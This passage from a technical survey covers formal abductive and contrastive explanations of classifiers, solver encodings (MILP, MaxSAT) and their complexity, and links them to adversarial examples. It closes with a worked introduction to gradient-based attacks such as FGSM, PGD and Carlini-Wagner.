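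The duality can expose missing explanations, as in an example from the same paper. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. It predicts "skip" for long books and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for all others. The instance is a short book by a known author that starts a new thread and that the user would read at work, so its class is "read". The paper gives {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation. If it were, {thread} would be a contrastive explanation, because it shares a feature with that set. But changing only the thread feature gives a short follow-up by a known author, which the tree still classifies as "read". The paper omits the abductive explanation {length, author}. With both abductive explanations included, the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}.

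The duality also makes it possible to list both kinds of explanation together. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a procedure for this, modelled on an algorithm called MARCO that lists the causes of inconsistency in a formula:

1. Use a SAT solver to pick a set U of features that contains no contrastive explanation found so far and shares a feature with every abductive explanation found so far.
2. Ask whether freeing U can change the class.
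3. If it can, shrink U to a contrastive explanation by fixing its features one at a time.
4. If it cannot, the features outside U force the class. Shrink them to an abductive explanation by freeing them one at a time.
5. Repeat until no suitable U exists.

For the book, the procedure might start with the empty set. Freeing no features leaves the prediction unchanged, so the procedure reduces the four fixed features to {length, thread}. The next candidate could be {thread}, which also fails and yields {length, author}. The candidate {length} succeeds because the user skips long books. The only other way to meet the conditions is to free both thread and author, which also succeeds. No candidates remain after these four rounds, each of which has produced one of the four explanations.

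A longer list of contrastive explanations gives an attacker more choice, which matters because some features may be impossible to alter in practice. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that complete lists of explanations are feasible for at least one type of model, the decision list, which is an ordered list of rules. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists, the longest of which had 2,055 rules. For each one, they found all explanations of both kinds for every instance in the data within half an hour. The contrastive explanations were short, averaging at most 2.8 features on any dataset, and there were at most 20.8 per instance on average.

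### Subset-minimal, fewest features and shortest distance

The order in which the loop fixes features determines whether it finds the fewest features. For the instance (0, 0, 0) from the first section, it returns {3} if it fixes features 1 and 2 first, but {1, 2} if it fixes feature 3 first. The searches from the previous section that use MaxSAT or smallest hitting sets do find the fewest features.

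Changing the fewest features is in turn not the same as moving the shortest distance. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three real-valued features that makes the difference easy to calculate:

κ(x) = 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise.

The instance is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1 because 4 ≥ 2. Changing any one feature far enough gives class 0, so {1}, {2} and {3} are all contrastive explanations of the smallest possible size.

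But the distances differ greatly. Suppose no feature may change by more than t, a limit on the L-infinity distance. The smallest change that reaches class 0 lowers x₁ and raises x₂ and x₃ until x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4x₁. The table shows how large t must be for each choice of free features.

| Free features | Condition for class 0 | t must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4(1 − t) < 2 | 0.5 |
| {2} or {3} | 4 < 2 + t | 2 |
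| {2, 3} | 4 < 2 + 2t | 1 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 4(1 − t) < 2 + t | 0.4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4(1 − t) < 2 + 2t | 1/3 |

If the loop fixes the features in the order 1, 2, 3, it returns {3}, and the adversarial example must move x₃ by more than 2. In the order 3, 2, 1, it returns {1}, and moving x₁ by just over 0.5 is enough. The order alone can therefore make the required change four times as large. Even 0.5 is more than necessary, since spreading the change over all three features reduces it to just above 1/3.

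Listing every contrastive explanation would not help. The complete list is {1}, {2} and {3}, and the best of these needs a change of more than 0.5. The nearest adversarial examples change all three features, a set that is not subset-minimal. The 2019 theorem on nearest adversarial examples avoids this problem because its counterexamples specify values as well as features.

How much the goals conflict depends on the distance measure. Let a be the decrease in x₁, and let b and c be the increases in x₂ and x₃. Near the instance, the class changes when 4a + b + c > 2. In L1, the nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond a distance of 0.5 and change only x₁, because x₁ counts four times as much as the other features. In L2, they lie just beyond 2/√18, or about 0.47, and change all three features, x₁ the most. L-infinity only counts the largest change, so moving x₂ and x₃ as far as x₁ does not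 increase the distance.

### Keeping the adversarial example close

A more basic problem with distance is that the plain loop's queries don't require the change to be small. When only feature 3 is left free, the solver may return x₃ = 3.1 or x₃ = 1,000, since both give class 0.

One remedy is to add a final call after the loop that looks for the input closest to v among those that belong to another class and differ from v only on Y. Ignatiev and colleagues note that a MILP solver can do this for neural networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, this would lower x₃ from 1,000 to just above 3, which is just over 2 away from its value in v. The change can't be reduced to 0.5, because the loop has already fixed x₁. Minimising over all features would give a change of just above 1/3, but the search would then no longer need an explanation,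 and it could change any number of features.

Another remedy is to have the loop try to fix the features that need the largest changes first, because the features it tries last are the most likely to remain free. Here x₂ or x₃ alone must change by more than 2 to alter the class, while x₁ needs to change by only 0.5, so fixing x₂ and x₃ first leads to {1}. This rule of thumb does not always give the smallest total change. Suppose that the class changes if we alter either one feature by 3 or two others by 2 each. The loop fixes the one that needs a change of 3 first and leaves the other two free, which gives a total change of 4 instead of 3.

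For image networks, Izza and Marques-Silva order the pixels by how sensitive the output is to each one, to discard irrelevant pixels quickly. They also tried LIME's importance scores, which worked poorly. LIME gave high scores to many pixels that were not part of the explanation and low scores to some that were.

The remaining remedy is to put the limit d(x, v) ≤ ε into every query. With an L-infinity limit of 0.6, the loop returns {1} regardless of the feature order, because x₂ and x₃ can't change the class within that distance even together. With a limit of 0.45 it returns {1, 2} or {1, 3}, and with 0.35 it returns all three features. A tighter limit thus gives a closer adversarial example that changes more features. If the limit is too tight, the first call finds no adversarial example, which proves that none exists within ε.

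### Distance-restricted explanations

A limit on the distance changes which sets count as explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva define a distance-restricted abductive explanation as a subset-minimal set X of features such that

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) ∧ d(x, v) ≤ ε → κ(x) = c,

and a distance-restricted contrastive explanation as a subset-minimal set Y such that

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ d(x, v) ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

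The ordinary definitions are the special case in which d is L0 and ε is the number of features, since every input is then within ε. Limiting the distance is useful in practice because many existing tools already decide whether a network has an adversarial example within ε. Any of these tools that can also fix features can run the loops above. Huang and Marques-Silva tried this with networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

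The hitting-set duality still holds for each ε, because its proof only needs every query to use the same limit. It also holds when there is no adversarial example within ε. There are then no contrastive explanations, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set, because the class stays the same even when no features are fixed. This fits the duality, since the empty set is the only minimal hitting set of an empty collection.

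The table gives both kinds of explanation for the instance (1, 1, 1) in L-infinity.

| ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

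A contrastive explanation for a small ε may not remain one for a larger ε. If a set of features can change the class within 0.45, it can also do so within 0.6, because the same witness still qualifies. But the larger ε may allow a proper subset to change the class, and the original set is then no longer subset-minimal. This happens to {1, 2} once ε exceeds 0.5, when x₁ can change the class by itself. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the collection of sets grows with ε when minimality is not required, and give a two-feature example in which a minimal set is lost.

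They also remark that the number of abductive explanations never falls as ε grows. Their own classifier is a counterexample in L-infinity, where the number goes from one to three, then to two, one, two and finally one. Anyone who raises ε therefore has to run the loop again to get a minimal set, although an adversarial example found at the smaller ε is still valid.

A distance-restricted contrastive explanation guarantees that there is an adversarial example within ε, but not that there is one any closer. Huang and Marques-Silva and, a year later, Izza and Marques-Silva make a stronger claim. They state that if an input x is within ε of v, and changing only the features on which x differs from v can change the class within ε, then there is an adversarial example no further from v than x is. This is true for L0, which counts only the number of changed features, but not for the other distances.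 In L1 with ε = 1, the input (0.9, 1, 1) differs from v = (1, 1, 1) only on feature x₁, and changing x₁ can change the class within that limit. But (0.9, 1, 1) is at distance 0.1 from v, and there is no adversarial example closer than 0.5.

### Guaranteeing the new class over a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only one input of another class, and the original class may return if a feature outside the explanation also shifts slightly. In the stricter, traditional account of counterfactual statements by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest situations in which A holds. Applying this directly to a classifier means finding all the nearest inputs of another class, and there can be thousands. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed a compromise that doesn't require listing the nearest inputs or defining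 a distance.

They call it a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It consists of a subset-minimal set Y of features to change, a witness w that agrees with v outside Y, and a set S of supporting features that keep their original values. Together they must guarantee a class q other than c:

∀x: (xᵢ = wᵢ for all i ∈ Y) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = q.

All features outside Y and S can take any value. (In a weaker version, the inputs only need to have some class other than c.)

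The sets Y in this definition are exactly the contrastive explanations or, for a particular class q, the subset-minimal sets that can produce q. If Y is a contrastive explanation with witness w, putting all the other features into S makes the formula cover only w, so it is true. Conversely, if the formula is true, then w has another class because it matches both conditions, which shows that Y can change the class. The new definition adds the support, which is useful when it is small.

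The construction starts with the loop for contrastive explanations, which supplies Y and w. A second loop then looks for an abductive explanation of w, the new input, instead of v:

```
q ← κ(w)
A ← all features
for each feature i outside Y:
    if every x that equals w on A \ {i} has κ(x) = q:
        A ← A \ {i}
return Y, w and S = A \ Y
```

For the instance (1, 0, 0), the first loop may return {3} and (1, 0, 1). The second loop then frees both x₁ and x₂, because x₃ = 1 is enough for class 1. The support is therefore empty, which means that setting x₃ to 1 gives class 1 whatever the other two features are. If the first loop instead returns {2} and (1, 1, 0), freeing x₁ would allow (0, 1, 0), which has class 0, so the second loop adds x₁ to the support. It can free x₃, so setting x₂ to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 gives class 1 whatever x₃ is.

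The second loop skips the features in Y because any set of features that forces class q when fixed at their values in w must contain all of Y. This is the central step in the proof. Suppose that some such set A′ leaves out a feature of Y. Let u be the input that takes its values from w on A′ and from v everywhere else. Its class is q because it matches w on A′. But w and v differ only on Y, so u differs from v only on features that are in both A′ and Y. These features form a proper subset of Y, and changing them alone changes the class, which contradicts the minimality of Y.

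Every set that forces the witness's class therefore contains all of Y, so testing those features would waste solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues state the slightly weaker result that some abductive explanation of the witness contains Y. They also state that no abductive explanation of the witness is a subset of Y. This is slightly too strong as printed, because {3} is an abductive explanation of (1, 0, 1) in their own example. Their proof only rules out proper subsets.

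With m features, the second loop makes at most m − |Y| calls, so the whole construction needs at most about twice as many calls as the search for a contrastive explanation alone. The first loop checks whether some input has another class, while the second checks whether all inputs in a region have class q, which a solver does by looking for an input in the region with a different class.

The size of the support depends on the order of the features and on the witness. In Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, the input (0.49, 1, 1) has class 0 because 4 · 0.49 is just below 2. If x₂ or x₃ fell to 0, the class would return to 1, so both must be in the support and the guarantee covers only that one input. The input (0, 1, 1) also changes only x₁, but when x₁ is 0 the class is 0 for all values of x₂ and x₃, so the support is empty. This input is about twice as far from the instance, at a distance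 of 1 instead of 0.51.

A smaller perturbation can thus mean a narrower guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues allow an optional step between the two loops that improves the witness by changing only the features in Y. For ReLU networks, one MILP call can find the witness with the largest margin between the score of its class and the next-highest score, which tends to reduce the support. A similar call can instead minimise the size of the change. Someone who controls the input exactly would prefer the smaller change, but the larger margin is safer if other features may vary before the input reaches the model.

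The literals on Y and S, with their values in w, form an absolute explanation of class q. They are therefore a counterexample to c in the sense of the 2019 theorems, found without listing any others. As with any counterexample to c, applying them to any instance of class c changes its class. For example, the explanation {3} found for (1, 0, 0) is the literal x₃ = 1, which turns the instance (0, 0, 0) into the adversarial example (0, 0, 1) without another call to the solver.

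## What the solver does and what it costs

Both routes to an adversarial example require a solver to determine whether any input can get a different class while certain features keep their values. The solver can do this only after someone has rewritten the model as constraints. The type of model determines how to rewrite it and largely determines how long the solver takes.

### A ReLU as linear constraints

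A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs y = max(0, z). A MILP solver accepts the sum as it stands, but the maximum isn't linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express it exactly with one extra variable. Suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let a be either 0 or 1, and require

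y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints leave only y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth leave only y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the unit is active. Repeating these constraints for every unit describes the whole network.

Take a network with a single unit, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. It returns class 1 if y is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. The instance (0.2, 0.3) has class 0, because z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −0.5 and y is therefore 0. Since z lies between −1 and 1, the nearest input of class 1 in L-infinity is the solution to this problem:

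minimise t subject to
|x₁ − 0.2| ≤ t, |x₂ − 0.3| ≤ t,
y ≥ 0.5, y ≥ z, y ≤ a, y ≤ z + 1 − a.

With a = 0, y can't exceed 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.5. With a = 1, y equals z, so class 1 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The instance's inputs add up to 0.5, so their sum must rise by at least 1. The largest single change is smallest when each input rises by 0.5, so the nearest point in class 1 is (0.7, 0.8), at distance 0.5.

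Trying both values of a works for one unit, but k units have 2ᵏ combinations. A MILP solver therefore starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. In the example, y cannot exceed a or z + 1 − a, so it cannot exceed their average, (z + 1)/2. This upper bound reaches 0.5 as soon as z reaches 0, and the solver finds the point (0.45, 0.55) at distance 0.25. The real network gives that point class 0, but the relaxed problem allows everything the real one allows, so the result proves that no adversarial example is closer than 0.25.

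The solver then branches, setting a to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in the other. The first has no solution and the second gives (0.7, 0.8). In a larger network it would branch many times, and it could discard any subproblem whose lower bound exceeded the distance of the best adversarial example found so far.

Tjeng and colleagues show that this scheme can encode the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances without additional integer variables. L0 needs one integer variable per feature to record whether that feature has changed.

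### Why the bounds matter

If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. If l is at least 0, it always outputs z. Neither case needs the variable a, so only the remaining units, called unstable, can cause branching.

Suppose each input in the example may change by at most 0.2. Then x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ at most 0.5, so z is at most −0.1 and the unit is always inactive. With a limit of 0.4, the unit is unstable, but z is at most 0.3, so y can't reach 0.5 and the solver again doesn't need to branch. If it had kept the bounds on z for the full range of inputs, −1 and 1, then (0.45, 0.55) would have satisfied the relaxed problem and the solver would have had to branch.

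The quickest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest possible values of a unit's inputs. It is exact in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently, but looser in later layers, whose inputs all depend on the same features. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues use it only for units that interval arithmetic has left unstable.

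Tjeng and colleagues timed queries on two handwritten-digit networks with the same layout and 4,804 ReLUs each, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The first network, trained to be provably robust, averaged 121 unstable units and 3.5 seconds per query, while the second, trained on adversarial examples, averaged 546 unstable units and 136 seconds. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only the nearby ones, the first network's average query time rose to 58 seconds.

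This is a problem for ordinary explanations, because their free features can take any value, which makes the bounds wide. Distance-restricted explanations keep the bounds narrow. This difference largely explains why Tjeng and colleagues could check a network with 107,496 ReLUs, while ordinary explanations were still limited to a few tens of ReLUs in 2023. The large network classified small colour photographs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of them. However, the network misclassified 73 per cent of the unperturbed test images.

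### Branch and bound for larger networks

Solving a linear program at every branch is itself slow for a large network. Many verifiers use cheaper bounds but keep the branching. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the general scheme, which works as follows when the verifier splits on ReLUs:

1. Compute bounds on the network's outputs over the region in question. If they show that no other class can win, the region is finished.
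2. Otherwise, run the network on an input that the bounds suggest. If it has another class, it is an adversarial example and the search ends.
3. If it does not, the alarm may be false. Choose an unstable ReLU, treat it as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, and return to step 1 for each.

For example, suppose a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and another class requires an output of at least 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to rule out the other class. The solver then splits on whether the first unit is active. If it is, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If it isn't, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1, so one split is enough to rule out the other class.

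The relaxed linear constraints would have given a bound of 1 here without any split. A verifier therefore has to balance the time it spends on each bound against the number of splits. In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of subproblems.

### Tree ensembles as clauses and weights

A tree ensemble needs less arithmetic because it only compares features with thresholds. In boosted trees, each leaf holds a score for one class, and the class with the highest total wins. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) describes an encoding and illustrates it with six small trees that assign iris flowers to three species. The trees compare petal length with four thresholds (2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85), which divide it into five intervals.

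The hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, describe the intervals and the paths. Each threshold has a true-or-false variable, and clauses keep these variables consistent, so that a length below 2.45 is also below 3. Each leaf has a variable that is true exactly when all the conditions on its path hold, and exactly one leaf variable in each tree must be true.

The encoding uses the leaf scores as weights in the solver's objective rather than using clauses to state which class wins, because writing sums of scores as clauses can make the formula very large. For each rival class, the solver looks for the largest lead the rival can have over the current class. If this lead is negative, the rival can't win, whatever values the free features take. If it is positive, the solution describes an input that the model assigns to the rival class. A model with K classes needs up to K − 1 such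 searches for every check.

One flower has a petal length of 1.4, a petal width of 0.2 and a sepal width of 3.5, and the trees classify it as setosa with a score of 0.723. If we fix only the petal length, the score for setosa stays the same. Versicolor can reach 0.641 at most, and virginica stays at −0.416. Both leads are negative, so petal length alone is an abductive explanation. Freeing petal length and fixing everything else gives these scores:

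| Petal length | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.45 | 0.723 | −0.404 | −0.416 |
| 2.45 to below 3 | −0.415 | −0.404 | −0.416 |
| 3 to below 4.75 | −0.415 | −0.067 | −0.416 |
| 4.75 and above | −0.415 | −0.067 | 0.162 |

Petal length alone is therefore also a contrastive explanation. The nearest adversarial example has a petal length of 2.45, a change of 1.05, and gives versicolor a lead of 0.012. A solver that maximises this lead would return a length of 3 or more, a change of at least 1.6, where the lead is 0.349. But the solver may also stop as soon as the lead is no longer negative, so it could return either example.

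A search for the nearest input uses the objective to minimize distance, so the condition on the class has to go into the hard constraints. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compare several solvers that work this way. An existing MaxSAT method could only handle forests in which each tree casts one vote, so they extended it to weighted scores by translating the sums into clauses.

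They also propose a constraint programming model, in which each numerical feature has a variable that holds the number of the interval its value falls in. The solver repeatedly removes values that no solution can contain. The penalty for choosing an interval is the distance from the instance to the interval's nearer end, so the solver never has to search over real numbers. On ten datasets, the constraint programming approach performed best overall. MaxSAT did particularly well on forests with one vote per tree, and MILP was competitive when the time spent building the model could be spread over many queries.

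*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2022 encoding to random forests with simple or weighted votes. It also saves searches when there are many classes. The inputs found while the loop computes a contrastive explanation mostly belong to the same two or three classes, in long runs, so testing the most recent winning class first often answers the query on the first search.

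### What a solver must offer, and what a timeout does

Huang and Marques-Silva require a solver that can fix features, which is usually easy to provide because setting a feature's lower and upper limits to the same value fixes it. They also require soundness and completeness. If the solver is sound, any adversarial example it returns is real. Completeness guarantees the results that depend on no adversarial example existing, including abductive explanations, minimality and lower bounds on the distance. Of these properties, a time limit affects only completeness.

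In the one-ReLU example, neither input can change the class alone. Even raising x₁ to 1 gives a sum of only 1.3. So {1} and {2} are both abductive explanations, and {1, 2} is the only contrastive one. If the loop for abductive explanations tries to free x₁ first, it returns {2}. If both of its queries time out, it returns {1, 2}, which still forces class 0 but is twice as large as necessary. If the loop instead treated the timeouts as proof that no adversarial example exists, it would free both features and return the empty set, wrongly implying that every input has class 0.

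When a query times out, the loop for contrastive explanations leaves the feature free, which assumes that no witness exists. This assumption tends to be correct, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds a witness but must rule out the whole region when there is none, so queries without a witness are more likely to time out. In the abductive loop, the same timeouts make the explanation larger.

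The final witness may change fewer features than the returned set contains, so the L0 distance should be computed from the witness. If there is no distance limit, the first call doesn't need a solver, because any known input of another class can serve as the first witness. The loop then always returns a real adversarial example, no matter how many queries time out.

The other methods also have a safe response to a timeout:

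| Method | Safe response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Search that breaks a growing list of explanations | keep the literal it was trying to drop | the lower bound still holds, but each explanation rules out fewer candidates |
| Search for the fewest features with hitting sets | set the candidate aside and try another | the adversarial example is real, but a smaller change may exist |
| Listing all explanations | skip the candidate | the list may be incomplete |
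| Second loop for conjunctive counterfactuals | keep the feature in the support | the guarantee holds but covers a smaller region |
| MILP search for the nearest input | take the best input found so far | the minimum lies between the solver's lower bound and that input's distance |

For the last of these, suppose the solver had stopped before branching in the one-ReLU example, when the only known input of class 1 was (1, 1), at distance 0.8. We would then know that the minimum distance was between 0.25 and 0.8.

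An incomplete list can also mislead anyone who builds on it, as the dolphin and book examples showed.

### How large the models can be

Early solvers could compute unrestricted explanations for networks with about 20 ReLUs. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva handled larger networks by restricting the distance from the input. They used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five features, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each query to the solver, Marabou, had a time limit of 4,800 seconds, and each explanation took five queries. They computed abductive explanations for L-infinity limits of 0.05 and 0.1. The larger limit took longer because the solver had more inputs to rule out.

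These networks had more than ten times as many ReLUs as the earlier ones, but only five features, which kept the number of queries small. Even so, one explanation would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes if every query had used all its allotted time.

Networks that make a series of decisions are harder still. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, consider networks that steer a robot. The direct way to explain k decisions in a row is to join k copies of the network into one, but the time for each query may then grow exponentially. They avoid much of this growth by fixing all the features of later steps while they work on an earlier one, so the solver only needs the copies up to that step.

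Later work has tried to reduce the computation that the queries need. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller abstraction and refines the abstraction when it is too coarse to confirm an explanation. FaVeX, from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), and FAME also aim to explain networks that the simple loop cannot handle.

Published experiments without a distance limit still use small networks. In their 2026 study of counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues used 21 networks, each with up to 60 features and 24 ReLUs in two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The MILP solver finished all 3,755 explanations within the five-minute limit, most of them in well under a second. Since nothing timed out, the experiment doesn't show how much larger the networks could have been.

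Solvers can handle tree ensembles of a practical size. The 2022 MaxSAT experiments used 50 trees per class with a depth of at most three or four. The MaxSAT approach took 3.2 seconds on average, and 42 seconds at most, to compute an abductive explanation. An SMT solver took 16.7 seconds on average and nearly 25 minutes at most, even though its encoding was much smaller. These results may not carry over to much bigger ensembles. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (2026) that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the trees become more numerous and deeper. They turned instead to rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure.

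### Which models are easy to explain

For some models, computing an explanation takes only polynomial time. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, where each feature can independently reduce the current class's lead by up to a fixed amount. If the lead is 5 and the four features can reduce it by up to 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, the smallest contrastive explanation has two features, because the first two together can change the class but no single feature can. The same method works for naive Bayes classifiers, which also add up one term per feature. Izza and colleagues note that for both types, one can list the abductive explanations with only polynomial time between one and the next.

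A decision tree is easy to handle because it has a limited number of leaves. For each leaf that predicts another class, we list the features whose values in the instance violate the conditions on the path to that leaf. In the book example from the previous section, the two "skip" leaves give {length} and {thread, author}, which are the contrastive explanations. The shortest list is always a smallest contrastive explanation. To find the nearest adversarial example, we move the features on each list to the nearest values the path permits and compare the distances.

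An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every list. Marques-Silva describes how to find a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time by dropping features as long as every list still contains at least one of those that remain. Finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard even for a single tree.

| Model | One subset-minimal abductive explanation | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
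|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or naive Bayes, two classes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Tree ensemble or neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are probably harder than those a SAT solver handles. Finding the smallest abductive explanation is one such problem. The solver must choose a set of features and then prove that every input matching the original on those features gets the same prediction. To find the smallest contrastive explanation, the solver can choose the features to change and an input that changes the prediction together, in a single optimisation problem. An attacker who wants to change as few features as possible needs only the contrastive explanation, which is the easier of the two to find.

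Izza and colleagues prove that even checking a proposed explanation is hard for random forests. For an abductive explanation, showing that its features force the predicted class requires a proof about all inputs, and showing that the set is minimal requires an example for each feature. Problems that combine these two tasks form the complexity class Dᵖ, and checking either kind of explanation is among the hardest problems in that class.

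The proof for abductive explanations turns a logical formula into a forest. The formula is true if at least one of its n conditions holds. Each condition becomes a tree that votes for class 1 when the condition holds and for class 0 otherwise, and another n − 1 trees always vote for class 1. Class 1 needs n of the 2n − 1 votes, so it wins exactly when at least one condition holds. Explaining the forest is then as hard as finding a minimal set of values that makes the formula true.

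These results concern strict guarantees. A probabilistic explanation only has to preserve the class with a given probability when the other features vary at random, and fixing another feature can lower that probability. Suppose a classifier with two binary features predicts class 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. For the instance (1, 1), the probability of class 1 is 3/4 when both features vary, but only 1/2 when x₁ is fixed at 1. Checking that no single feature can be dropped therefore doesn't prove that a set is minimal, and finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

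*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that the problem becomes easier if the probability is averaged over all instances. Finding a subset-minimal set then takes polynomial time for decision trees. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this holds for any model, including neural networks. But an average over a dataset doesn't show where a particular instance's class changes, so these faster methods don't produce adversarial examples for that instance.

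## Gradient-based and search-based attacks

A solver needs the model rewritten as constraints, whereas an attack only has to run the model on one input after another. Attacks therefore take much less computation, and researchers routinely use them on image networks far larger than those in the explanation experiments above.

### Following the gradient

A neural network computes a score for each class in a forward pass. A backward pass then works back from the output to the input to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. A gradient-based attack usually uses the gradient of a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the current class c. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to c.

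The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014. It computes

x = v + ε · sign(∇ℓ(v)),

where sign replaces positive entries of the gradient with 1 and negative ones with −1, and leaves zeros as they are. Each feature with a non-zero entry moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. For L2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, as Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) explain in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*.

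The method works perfectly on Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, where the instance (1, 1, 1) keeps class 1 as long as 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is at least 0. This score starts at 2 and has the gradient (4, −1, −1). To lower it, the sign step reduces x₁ by ε and raises x₂ and x₃ by ε:

4(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) − (1 + ε) = 2 − 6ε.

The class changes as soon as ε exceeds 1/3, which is the smallest possible L-infinity distance. The step is optimal because the score is linear. If no feature moves by more than ε, a linear score with gradient g can fall by at most ε · Σ|gᵢ|, and the sign step achieves this maximum. But the step always has size ε, so an attacker who doesn't know the minimum has to try several values of ε.

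In most networks the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed input. In L-infinity, Π clips each feature to the range from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε and to the feature's domain. The attack usually starts from a random allowed point and may restart several times.

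### A zero gradient and ten restarts

The sign method fails on the one-ReLU network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which returns class 1 if y is at least 0.5. At the instance (0.2, 0.3), the ReLU is inactive, so y and its gradient are both zero. The sign step therefore leaves the instance unchanged for every ε, even though (0.7, 0.8) is an adversarial example at distance 0.5.

PGD with random starts does better. For ε = 0.5 and inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ can range from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0 to 0.8, which gives a rectangle of area 0.56. The gradient is non-zero only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. That part of the rectangle is a right-angled triangle with its corner at (0.7, 0.8), two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125. A uniformly random start therefore has a usable gradient with probability 0.125/0.56, or about 22 per cent. From there, each step raises both inputs until clipping stops them at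 (0.7, 0.8). From any other start, the attack never moves. Ten restarts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.223)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92.

In the other 8 per cent of cases, all ten attempts fail. They also all fail when ε = 0.45, because no adversarial example exists. The attacker can't tell these two situations apart from the failures alone, whereas a MILP solver can determine whether an adversarial example exists in each. The attacker also can't know how many restarts are enough. If only one start in a thousand had a usable gradient, it would take about 2,500 restarts to reach the same 92 per cent.

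### Minimum-distance attacks

The attacks so far need a limit ε. Others minimise the distance itself, and the best known of these is the attack by Carlini and Wagner. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, give the general objective as a loss plus a distance. A typical version is

minimise d(x, v) + λ · max(0, m(x)),

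where the margin m(x) is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The second term is a penalty that disappears once another class has caught up, and λ is its weight.

For the classifier with the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, we can use the score as the margin and the squared L2 distance as d. If λ is below 2/9, the penalty is too weak and the best solution is still in class 1. If λ is 2/9 or more, the best solution is the nearest point on the boundary, at the minimum L2 distance of about 0.47 found earlier. The boundary belongs to class 1, so in practice the attack must also require the other class to lead by a small amount.

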